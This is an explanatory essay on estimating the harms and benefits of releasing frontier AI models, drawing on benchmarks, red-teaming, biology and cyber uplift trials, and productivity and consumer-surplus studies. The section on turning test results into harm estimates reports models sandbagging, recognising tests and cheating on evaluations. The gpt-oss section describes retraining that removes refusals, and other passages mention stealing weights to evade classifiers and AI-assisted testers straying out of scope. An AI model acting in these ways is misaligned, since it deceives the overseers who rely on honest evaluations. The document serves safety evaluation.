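A question-and-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that measures what a model knows and how well it reasons from that knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems that come up in laboratory work. The experts who took it averaged 22%, and Anthropic reported a score of 57% for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. The main expense is building such a test, and running it on another model is then cheap. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of building the virology test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, at about $2.9 million.

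Low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that knows less virology than a virologist is unlikely to replace one as an adviser, and until recently companies could use low scores to help rule out danger. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. A score that high can't rule out danger, but it also doesn't show that a person with the model could carry out the work. There is no accepted way to turn a score of 57% into a value for *P*.

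In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to help with a harmful project and judge how useful its help was. More than a dozen did this with Claude Mythos Preview. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could offer. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic had decided to treat a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a meaningful sign that the model could help develop new kinds of weapons.

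Red-teamers can notice things that a benchmark misses. These red-teamers found that the model preferred complicated plans to simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. But a rating of 2 is still not a probability. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team reports rarely include a baseline showing what the same people could do with ordinary tools. Several of Anthropic's experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may fail to spot mistakes outside their own field.

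Red-teaming takes longer than automated testing, so Anthropic ran it on an earlier version of the model. The company then used the automated tests to argue that the released version was about as capable as the earlier one.

### Tasks for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. Testers give agents hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. They also put agents in a cyber range, an emulated network where the agents must chain several steps. In biology, testers give agents a long design task on a computer. A single run takes hours or days, but specialists must first build the environment and the scoring guide.

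Agent tasks measure whether a model can finish a piece of work. For computer attacks, the result is fairly close to *P*, because the real attack also happens on a computer. In biology, they cover only the planning, since somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to danger. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 0.77 on one long virology task, while its predecessor scored 0.81. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps for which the scoring guide gave credit, and did not regard it as a real decline in ability. Relying on the 0.80 threshold alone would have made the more capable model appear safer than its predecessor.

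### Uplift trials in biology

In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The task is a harmless proxy that requires some of the same skills as an attack. An uplift trial comes closer than any other test available before release to measuring the two values of *P* in the harm formula, with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial included 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, over eight weeks and 39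 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

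The partial results lean towards a modest benefit. Success rates were higher with the models in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3% (*p* = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in that task was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

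A null result like this does not justify estimating the added harm as zero. Suppose a threat pathway has an expected harm of $100 million a year without AI, and the models change only the chance of success. Multiplying that chance by the estimated 1.32 would add $32 million a year, with an interval from a reduction of $31 million to an increase of $135 million. But a tenfold increase in the chance of success looks very unlikely for novices using models of that generation.

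The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR, whose staff helped run it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's result. METR reports that the result surprised most of them, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Estimates of *P* based only on expert judgement may therefore have been too high.

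A trial that used models of the same generation but no laboratory had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them, while 47 people with scientific training and programming experience each worked either with models or without them. Novices with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

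The difference between the two trials suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle in the laboratory. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because it shows people what to do with their hands. But the models' mistakes also mattered. In the task where participants had to choose genetic sequences and materials, the models often suggested the wrong ones. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so the null result could become outdated even if laboratory work gets no easier.

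Anthropic has tested later models with people who have more training. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and ten using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the Mythos group had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures.

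Anthropic's trial compared a new model with an existing one, as an estimate of marginal harm requires. Active Site's control group had no AI, so its result measures how much the models of 2025 added to the internet, not how much one more release adds to the models already available. But Anthropic's trial was small, which weakens its result. An earlier group of ten using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, though it could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If small groups and slightly different conditions can reverse the order of those two models, they could also explain part of the improvement with Mythos Preview.

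In a test of Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three people tried to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. A harmless exercise produced a more worrying result. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, designed ways to protect crops from a hypothetical plant disease. Three of the biologists were generalists, and two of their teams outscored all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

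Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the company's threshold for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons but had not crossed it, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic treats both models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons of these kinds.

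### Uplift trials in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned the largest trial on hacking, which RAND describes in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in attacking networks and operating systems and in finding and exploiting software flaws. About half of them had AI tools. The advantage this gave them was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

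That result soon stopped being reassuring. RAND researchers later compared AI agents with people on offensive cyber tasks. In June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An assessment in May 2026 that relied on the first trial would have used evidence about a weaker kind of tool than attackers could already get.

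Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied 40 people who already had some skill as penetration testers, attacking networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience. One member of each pair used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through a coding agent, and the other worked without AI. After eight hours on the same test network, the testers with AI had more valid findings and had covered more of the machines, but they had also attacked systems outside the permitted area more often. A tester without AI got the highest individual score. Payments to participants totaled 40,000 yuan (roughly $6,000), so a trial on computers can cost far less than one in a laboratory.

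Yu and colleagues also let the AI work alone for the same amount of time, and it failed to get into any of the network's internal machines. More of the people with AI than without it found weaknesses on those machines. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, however, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate what people can do with it, depending on the task and on what the user contributes.

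### Tests of safeguards and records of misuse

Testers measure *s* by trying to obtain help that a model is supposed to refuse. The safeguards of mid-2025 did poorly in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information. Safeguards have since become more elaborate. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers (programs that screen requests) to restrict advanced biological research. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead. If that Opus model was already public, it is part of the baseline, and an attacker whose requests are all blocked gains nothing from the release.

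Since skilled attackers get past safeguards more often, testers need a separate value of *s* for each type of attacker. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. For such an attacker, *s* is close to zero however well the classifiers work. Testers also need to count the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, since blocking them reduces the benefits of release. Anthropic prioritized catching dangerous requests so that it could launch Fable sooner, and left improving precision for later.

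Testing safeguards can take days or weeks, and it can continue for as long as the model is in use if outsiders are rewarded for finding weaknesses. Building the safeguards takes longer. METR estimates that recent classifiers for biological and chemical weapons took teams of engineers months to build.

Models with open weights need a different test, because anyone can retrain them. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of retraining can often undo current methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. In some cases, retraining on ten unrelated examples was enough. Removing hazardous material from the data before training is harder to undo, but a user can still supply the missing information later.

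Records of real misuse are the strongest evidence that a threat pathway works, because real attackers have had to overcome every obstacle in it. They are also the main source of data on the number of attackers and attempts and on the damage done. Developers that monitor their own services can collect these records at little extra cost, and companies have published reports of criminals using models to write phishing messages and attack code. But before a release, the only records available are of older models, and they include only misuse that somebody noticed. Developers that release open weights cannot monitor their users. Tse and colleagues suggest that they look at abuse of similar hosted models and at modified copies on public websites.

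### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Ordinary safety tests would have shown only how the models behaved as released, so the company examined what an attacker could turn the larger one into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions. The first is whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

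Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the work. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The test had three parts:

1. **Removing refusals.** They trained the model further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
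2. **Raising dangerous ability.** For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and in using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.
3. **Comparing it with other models.** They ran the same tests on OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High", and on the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

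In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 and about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the tests, gpt-oss without the extra training was at most slightly better than the best existing open model.

In cybersecurity, the retrained model still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. The models usually failed for general reasons, such as using time poorly and giving up too early. For attackers who keep trying, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

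OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High". Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their results contributed to the decision to release.

Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond other open models, because they did not give those models the same harmful training. However, they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data were limited, their agent tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Attackers can also apply better methods to the same weights years later. One result casts doubt on mild filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

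The study covers only part of a harm estimate. No people took part, so it measured the model's ability rather than the uplift to a user. It also did not estimate the number of attackers or the damage they could do. It supports the narrower conclusion that the release would probably not change *P* much compared with what was already available. Wallace and colleagues add that developers of open models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

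### From a test result to an estimate of harm

An attack fails if any necessary step fails. A model that cannot help with a step that attackers find difficult is therefore unlikely to help them much, but success at one step does not show that an attacker could complete the others. Wallace and colleagues apply this reasoning to cyber ranges, arguing that a poor result strongly suggests that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but that a good result does not prove that it has reached "High". The participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A terrorist would have to get both without attracting attention, and would then still have to use what they had made.

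A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers got its best performance. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 lost much of its scientific ability when the user steered it badly. When Anthropic gave models more time and the graded reports of eight earlier attempts in one design task, Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure.

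The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker. A developer's experts may get more out of a model than a lone novice would, but perhaps no more than a state agency. METR points out that the level also rises after release, because other people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A test in the week before release should therefore allow for what users will learn over the following year.

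Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can bias results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, making the harm estimate too low. Anthropic saw signs of something similar in a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, which sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, but Anthropic thought the effect too small to change its conclusions. A model that exploits a loophole scores higher than its ability warrants. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it evaluated had cheated, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

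Test users also differ from attackers. Most trials report the average result for students or other volunteers, whereas harm depends on the few people who are both able and determined. An attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, ask an acquaintance for help or already have the relevant training. Active Site blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. METR argues that trials with teams of experts are essential for the worst risks, but they will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs from its tests of Mythos 5 would work.

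### The case for measuring uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should treat harmful capability uplift as a core safety measure. Uplift is how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it. They say neither benchmarks nor red-teaming measures this, because benchmarks tend to track a model's general ability and red-teaming usually stops when harmful text appears, before anyone has tried to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic already define some of their danger thresholds by the help a model gives people, so Vaccaro and colleagues are asking both companies to measure something their own policies describe.

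They want every trial to have at least three groups: people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The third group shows whether people add anything to the model, which the conflicting results from biology and cybersecurity make hard to guess. The main measure is the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

If 2% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, *U* is 5.

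Vaccaro and colleagues also want stricter statistics. Most research guards mainly against false alarms, but here it is worse to miss a dangerous model. A trial should therefore have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter (*U* = 5 in their example). To report that a model is safe, researchers should show that the uplift lies below a limit fixed in advance, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small. The Active Site result does fairly well by this standard, since its upper bound of 2.62 excludes a fivefold uplift in completing the core tasks, though not a doubling.

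The ratio alone is not enough for a cost-benefit analysis, because the harm formula uses both success rates. An increase in the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 and an increase from 10% to 50% both give *U* = 5, but the second adds a thousand times as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts.

The ratio is also unstable when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group, everyone has a 5% chance of success, and AI makes no difference. There is still a 24% chance that nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it, which would set off a false warning.

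Performance on a harmless proxy task may also be a poor predictor of performance in a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a proxy if, for example, it explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could leave almost three quarters unexplained, and nobody can ethically check the prediction with a real weapon. Uplift studies also measure only how much a model helps a human user. They cannot measure the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own, and they capture less of the danger from hacking as agents need less human help.

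Even so, a trial with and without the model is the only one of these tests that directly estimates a *change* in *P*. Benchmarks and agent tasks can show whether a new model differs so much from the one in the last trial that the estimate is out of date.

### The minimum evidence

A credible assessment would need at least the evidence below for each major threat pathway. If any of it is missing, the analyst should widen the range for the affected term instead of assuming that the model adds no risk.

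| Evidence | What it supplies | Minimum standard | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and agent tasks | Signs of a change in *P* | The same tests on the new model and on the best models already available, without refusals | Hours to days, once the tests exist |
| Proof of serious elicitation | Confidence that low scores are real | Scores at several levels of time, tools and computing; for open weights, harmful retraining as well | Days to weeks |
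| Checks for test recognition and cheating | Confidence in all the automated scores | A review of the model's reasoning and actions during tests, with suspicious runs reported | Days |
| Expert red-teaming | Obstacles that the other tests leave out | Several independent experts and a comparison with existing tools | Weeks |
| An uplift trial | *P* with and without AI | A recent model, enough people to detect the smallest uplift that matters, and both success rates with their intervals | Months; usually done on an earlier model |
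| Attacks on the safeguards | *s* for each type of attacker | Skilled outsiders with realistic time, and a count of harmless requests blocked | Days to weeks, then continuing after release |
| Records of crime and AI misuse | Numbers of attackers and attempts, damage, and the baseline | Records from before AI and from the latest comparable models, with an allowance for unseen cases | Collected continuously |

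## Estimating the benefit a release would add

The marginal benefit, *B(o) − B₀*, has several parts. Users gain when a model is worth more to them than they pay for it, a difference economists call consumer surplus. Employers gain when their staff produce more. A release can also speed up scientific and medical research, help companies repair security flaws (especially if defenders get the model first), give safety researchers a better model to study, and push rival developers to offer more for less money.

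The developer's profit counts too, except for the part that comes out of a rival's profit. Some of the other benefits overlap. When people value a chatbot because it shortens their working day, that value already includes part of the productivity gain, so an analyst who adds the benefits estimated from a survey of users to those from a study of workers may count the same saved hour twice.

### The formula for marginal benefit

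An analyst can divide users into groups *g*, such as programmers or hospital researchers, and add up the gains:

$$\Delta B = \sum_g n_g \times a_g \times T_g$$

Here *n* is the number of people in the group who would use the new model. The advantage *a* is how much more a year with it is worth to each of them than a year with the next best model, including any difference in price. *T* is the number of years until they could get an equally good model elsewhere.

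Suppose 10 million people would use a new model, each would get $60 a year more value from it than from the next best model, and a rival would release an equal model after three months. The release would add $150 million in benefit (10 million × $60 a year × 0.25 years). If the model's advantage shrank steadily to zero over those three months, the release would add $75 million.

Discoveries remain useful after rival models catch up, but a release often only makes them happen sooner. If a new model leads to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and researchers using a rival model would have found the same drug four months later, the release saves about 3,300 lives.

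A release can continue to add harm after it no longer adds benefit. If a rival offers an equally capable model with better safeguards, honest users can use that model just as well, but attackers will still find the less protected one more useful.

### How long a lead lasts

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Xu studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They found that the median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, counted from its fourth week on sale, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. Each of four leading models they examined faced at least 48 comparable or better releases from rivals while it was on sale, more than one every two weeks.

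These figures suggest that *T* is often weeks or months, at least for customers who can switch models by changing a line of code. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. The rate of switching also depends on what the model is used for. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play took seven months to halve and its share of translation did not fall at all.

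The next best alternative to a new model is sometimes the developer's own earlier model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell while use of competing models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, gained users without any obvious loss to the models Fradkin compared it with. A release that brings in new users adds more benefit, because their alternative was no model at all. But the paper covers only three releases, and some of the apparent newcomers may already have been using AI outside OpenRouter.

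The main benefit of a release can also be a lower price. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. Luna won 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both models, mostly on professional work and agent tasks, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Customers with that kind of work could get equal or better results for much less money.

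Expected profit, which every developer forecasts, is an imperfect estimate of a release's benefit to society. It includes profit taken from rivals, which is no gain to society, and leaves out the value buyers receive beyond what they pay. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, the profit taken from rivals is about three quarters of that extra value, so the two errors partly cancel, and the developer gains somewhat less than society does from a better AI model.

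### What people would accept to give up AI

To measure consumer surplus, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user in March 2026 would want $124.50. With 115.3 million adult users, the total is

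$$\$124.50 \times 12 \times 115.3 \text{ million} \approx \$172 \text{ billion a year}$$

The same method gave a surplus of $116 billion in July 2025. *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the researchers, which put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. The main developers' American revenue from these tools was about $7 billion that year, so an estimate based on prices alone would miss most of the value.

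Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, so a minority account for most of the estimated total. The estimate may be too low, because 12% of people refused even $500 and the calculation caps everyone's value at that amount. But the choice was hypothetical, and people often answer differently when real money is involved.

The larger problem for a release decision is that the $172 billion is the value of all AI tools together. An analyst needs to know how much money people would accept to give up one model while keeping all the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask that, but they found no statistically significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which may mean that the average user can easily replace one tool with another. At the survey's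 average value per user, the 10 million users in the example above would value all AI tools at about $15 billion a year, so the $150 million that the release adds is 1% of the total.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, an update by the same team, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users. The average value per user fell slightly, although OpenAI had released a new flagship model between the two estimates. The fall may be noise, but the data show no sign that each new model makes AI much more valuable to existing users.

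### Productivity trials and usage data

Most productivity trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) reports experiments with 4,867 software developers at three companies, in which early coding assistants raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 people produced advertisements for a think tank, and teams of people and AI made 50% more per worker than teams of people alone.

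*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closer to measuring marginal benefit because it compared 13 models with each other as well as with no AI. In the trial, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks from their own professions for a fixed payment, with a bonus for good work. Access to any of the models raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%, but each year of model progress cut the time per task by only about 8%. At that rate, a model three months ahead of its rivals would save about 2% of the time, or half a minute on a 25-minute task.

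Merali also found that newer models did better work by themselves, but people using them did not. Users may have stopped improving the result once it was good enough. Participants worked through a text chat with few tools, and they gained much less on tasks that required several steps with other software. Models that can now do such tasks as agents may improve on their predecessors by more than 8% a year.

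Developers can also estimate benefits from records of real use. Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations and estimated that Claude made tasks of about 90 minutes roughly 80% faster, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*. Such savings across the whole American economy could add as much as 1.8% a year to labour productivity growth. These estimates are again relative to having no AI, and a conversation rarely shows what the user did with the answer.

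Usage records are more helpful for finding where a better model would matter. Anthropic (2026) reported that computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, and that Claude succeeded less often as tasks got longer. Before a release, a developer could give the new model a sample of tasks that existing models fail. If the new model completes many of them, *a* is probably large for the people who need that work done.

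### From faster tasks to finished products

Saving time on a task is worth less if the rest of the work does not speed up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this using data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that write code without supervision, and the table shows their combined effect.

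| Stage of the work | Activity after adopting AI, as a multiple of activity without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The release figure includes no direct effect from unsupervised agents, which cannot publish software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, September 2026).

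Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for time spent on review. As a simplified example, give code *C* and review *R* equal weight. Output is then

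$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}R^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If code and review both start at 1 and code triples while review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The additional software did not lead to more use either. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on most of these platforms, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit.

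*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Ten months after the order, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled. This is consistent with the GitHub results, where most of the gain disappeared at stages after the pull request. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes and increasingly approved them without comment, but the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. The study did not measure whether customers received anything more valuable.

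He and colleagues also found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and then kept growing with practice. There was no clear additional increase after any of three frontier releases during the study. In the GitHub data, by contrast, the effects followed the timing of major model launches. The company's records did not show which model each developer was using, so the study could have missed a similar pattern. If people take most of a year to learn to use AI well, but a new model leads for only three months, then much of the gain comes from skills that carry over between models, and an analyst should not credit all of it to one release.

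### Discoveries and the spread of power

Surveys and trials cannot measure the value of a discovery that nobody has thought of. A developer could list the valuable uses of its earlier models and check which ones it had predicted. If half the value came from uses it hadn't predicted, it could estimate the next model's total benefit by doubling the benefit it can foresee. It would have to make a similar allowance for unpredicted harms.

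Scientists also have to use a model before it can help them. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) estimates that by 2024, scientists across all fields had adopted models with over 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times. Most scientists kept using small models while developers built ever larger ones. The potential benefit of frontier models to science may therefore be much larger than the benefit of one more release within a few months. But counting adoptions gives a routine use the same weight as a major discovery, even though one such discovery could outweigh thousands of routine uses.

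Some benefits go to people who never use the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, points out that developers who delay releasing their newest models still use them internally, including for AI research. Long delays therefore widen the gap between what a few companies can do and what everyone else knows about. Public release shows people what AI can do, gives outside safety researchers better models and reduces the concentration of power. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, instead of keeping it from the public for at least four months. It also acknowledges that a release helps rivals speed up their own AI research, and describes this as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model.

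The post does not quantify these effects. Part of the benefit is a lower chance that one company or government gains too much control, which has no market price. An analyst could instead ask how large the reduction would have to be to change the decision, and whether anyone finds one that large plausible.

### What open weights add

Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into outside oversight, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can train the model further themselves.

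Open weights also remain available after newer models appear. Developers typically stop serving a closed version after about 16 months, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that the number of papers citing models marked for retirement nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Once a developer switches off a closed model, nobody else can exactly repeat experiments that used it. For this benefit, *T* continues after a rival releases an equally capable model.

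In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published on the website AI Frontiers in August 2025, Ben Brooks argues that withholding open frontier models has large hidden downsides. Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who previously led public policy at Stability AI, warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a few companies. With open weights, businesses and public bodies can check a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their work and keep their data private. As a sign of demand, he cites more than 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. He wants firm evidence of harm before anyone restricts such models.

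Brooks does not estimate the hidden costs in money or lives, and his counts cover model families that include many small and old models. Those models may supply most of the value he describes. For example, a hospital can keep its records just as private with last year's open model as with this year's. A commenter on Greenblatt's post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* made a similar point about safety research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* supports the point for research in general, finding a median model size of 8 billion parameters among 22,883 papers that used open-weight language models.

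Some evidence supports the other side. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, found that small open models were losing share to medium and large ones, though it could not count small models that people run on their own computers. Researchers may also choose small models because they cannot afford the hardware for large ones, even where a large one would be more useful. And some small models get part of their ability from a large one. One of the commenter's own examples was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1. A developer could still publish the small model and keep the large one closed, which would provide some of the benefit with less risk.

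The baseline for a new open model also includes other open models, many of them Chinese. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that, among research papers that used only one family of models, 44% used open weights in 2026. Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek drove the recent growth in open-weight use, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. Another open model of equal ability would add little for researchers content with Qwen. It could add more for organisations that are unwilling or not allowed to use Chinese models, and it would make users less dependent on a few suppliers.

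### Whether analysts estimate benefits as carefully as harms

Researchers usually study the harms of a particular release in more detail than its benefits. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which is favourable to open release, lists benefits on two of its roughly twenty pages and offers no way to measure them. The rest is mostly about identifying, analysing and reducing risks. Studies of AI's economic benefits are often large and careful, but most estimate the value of having AI at all rather than the value a particular release would add.

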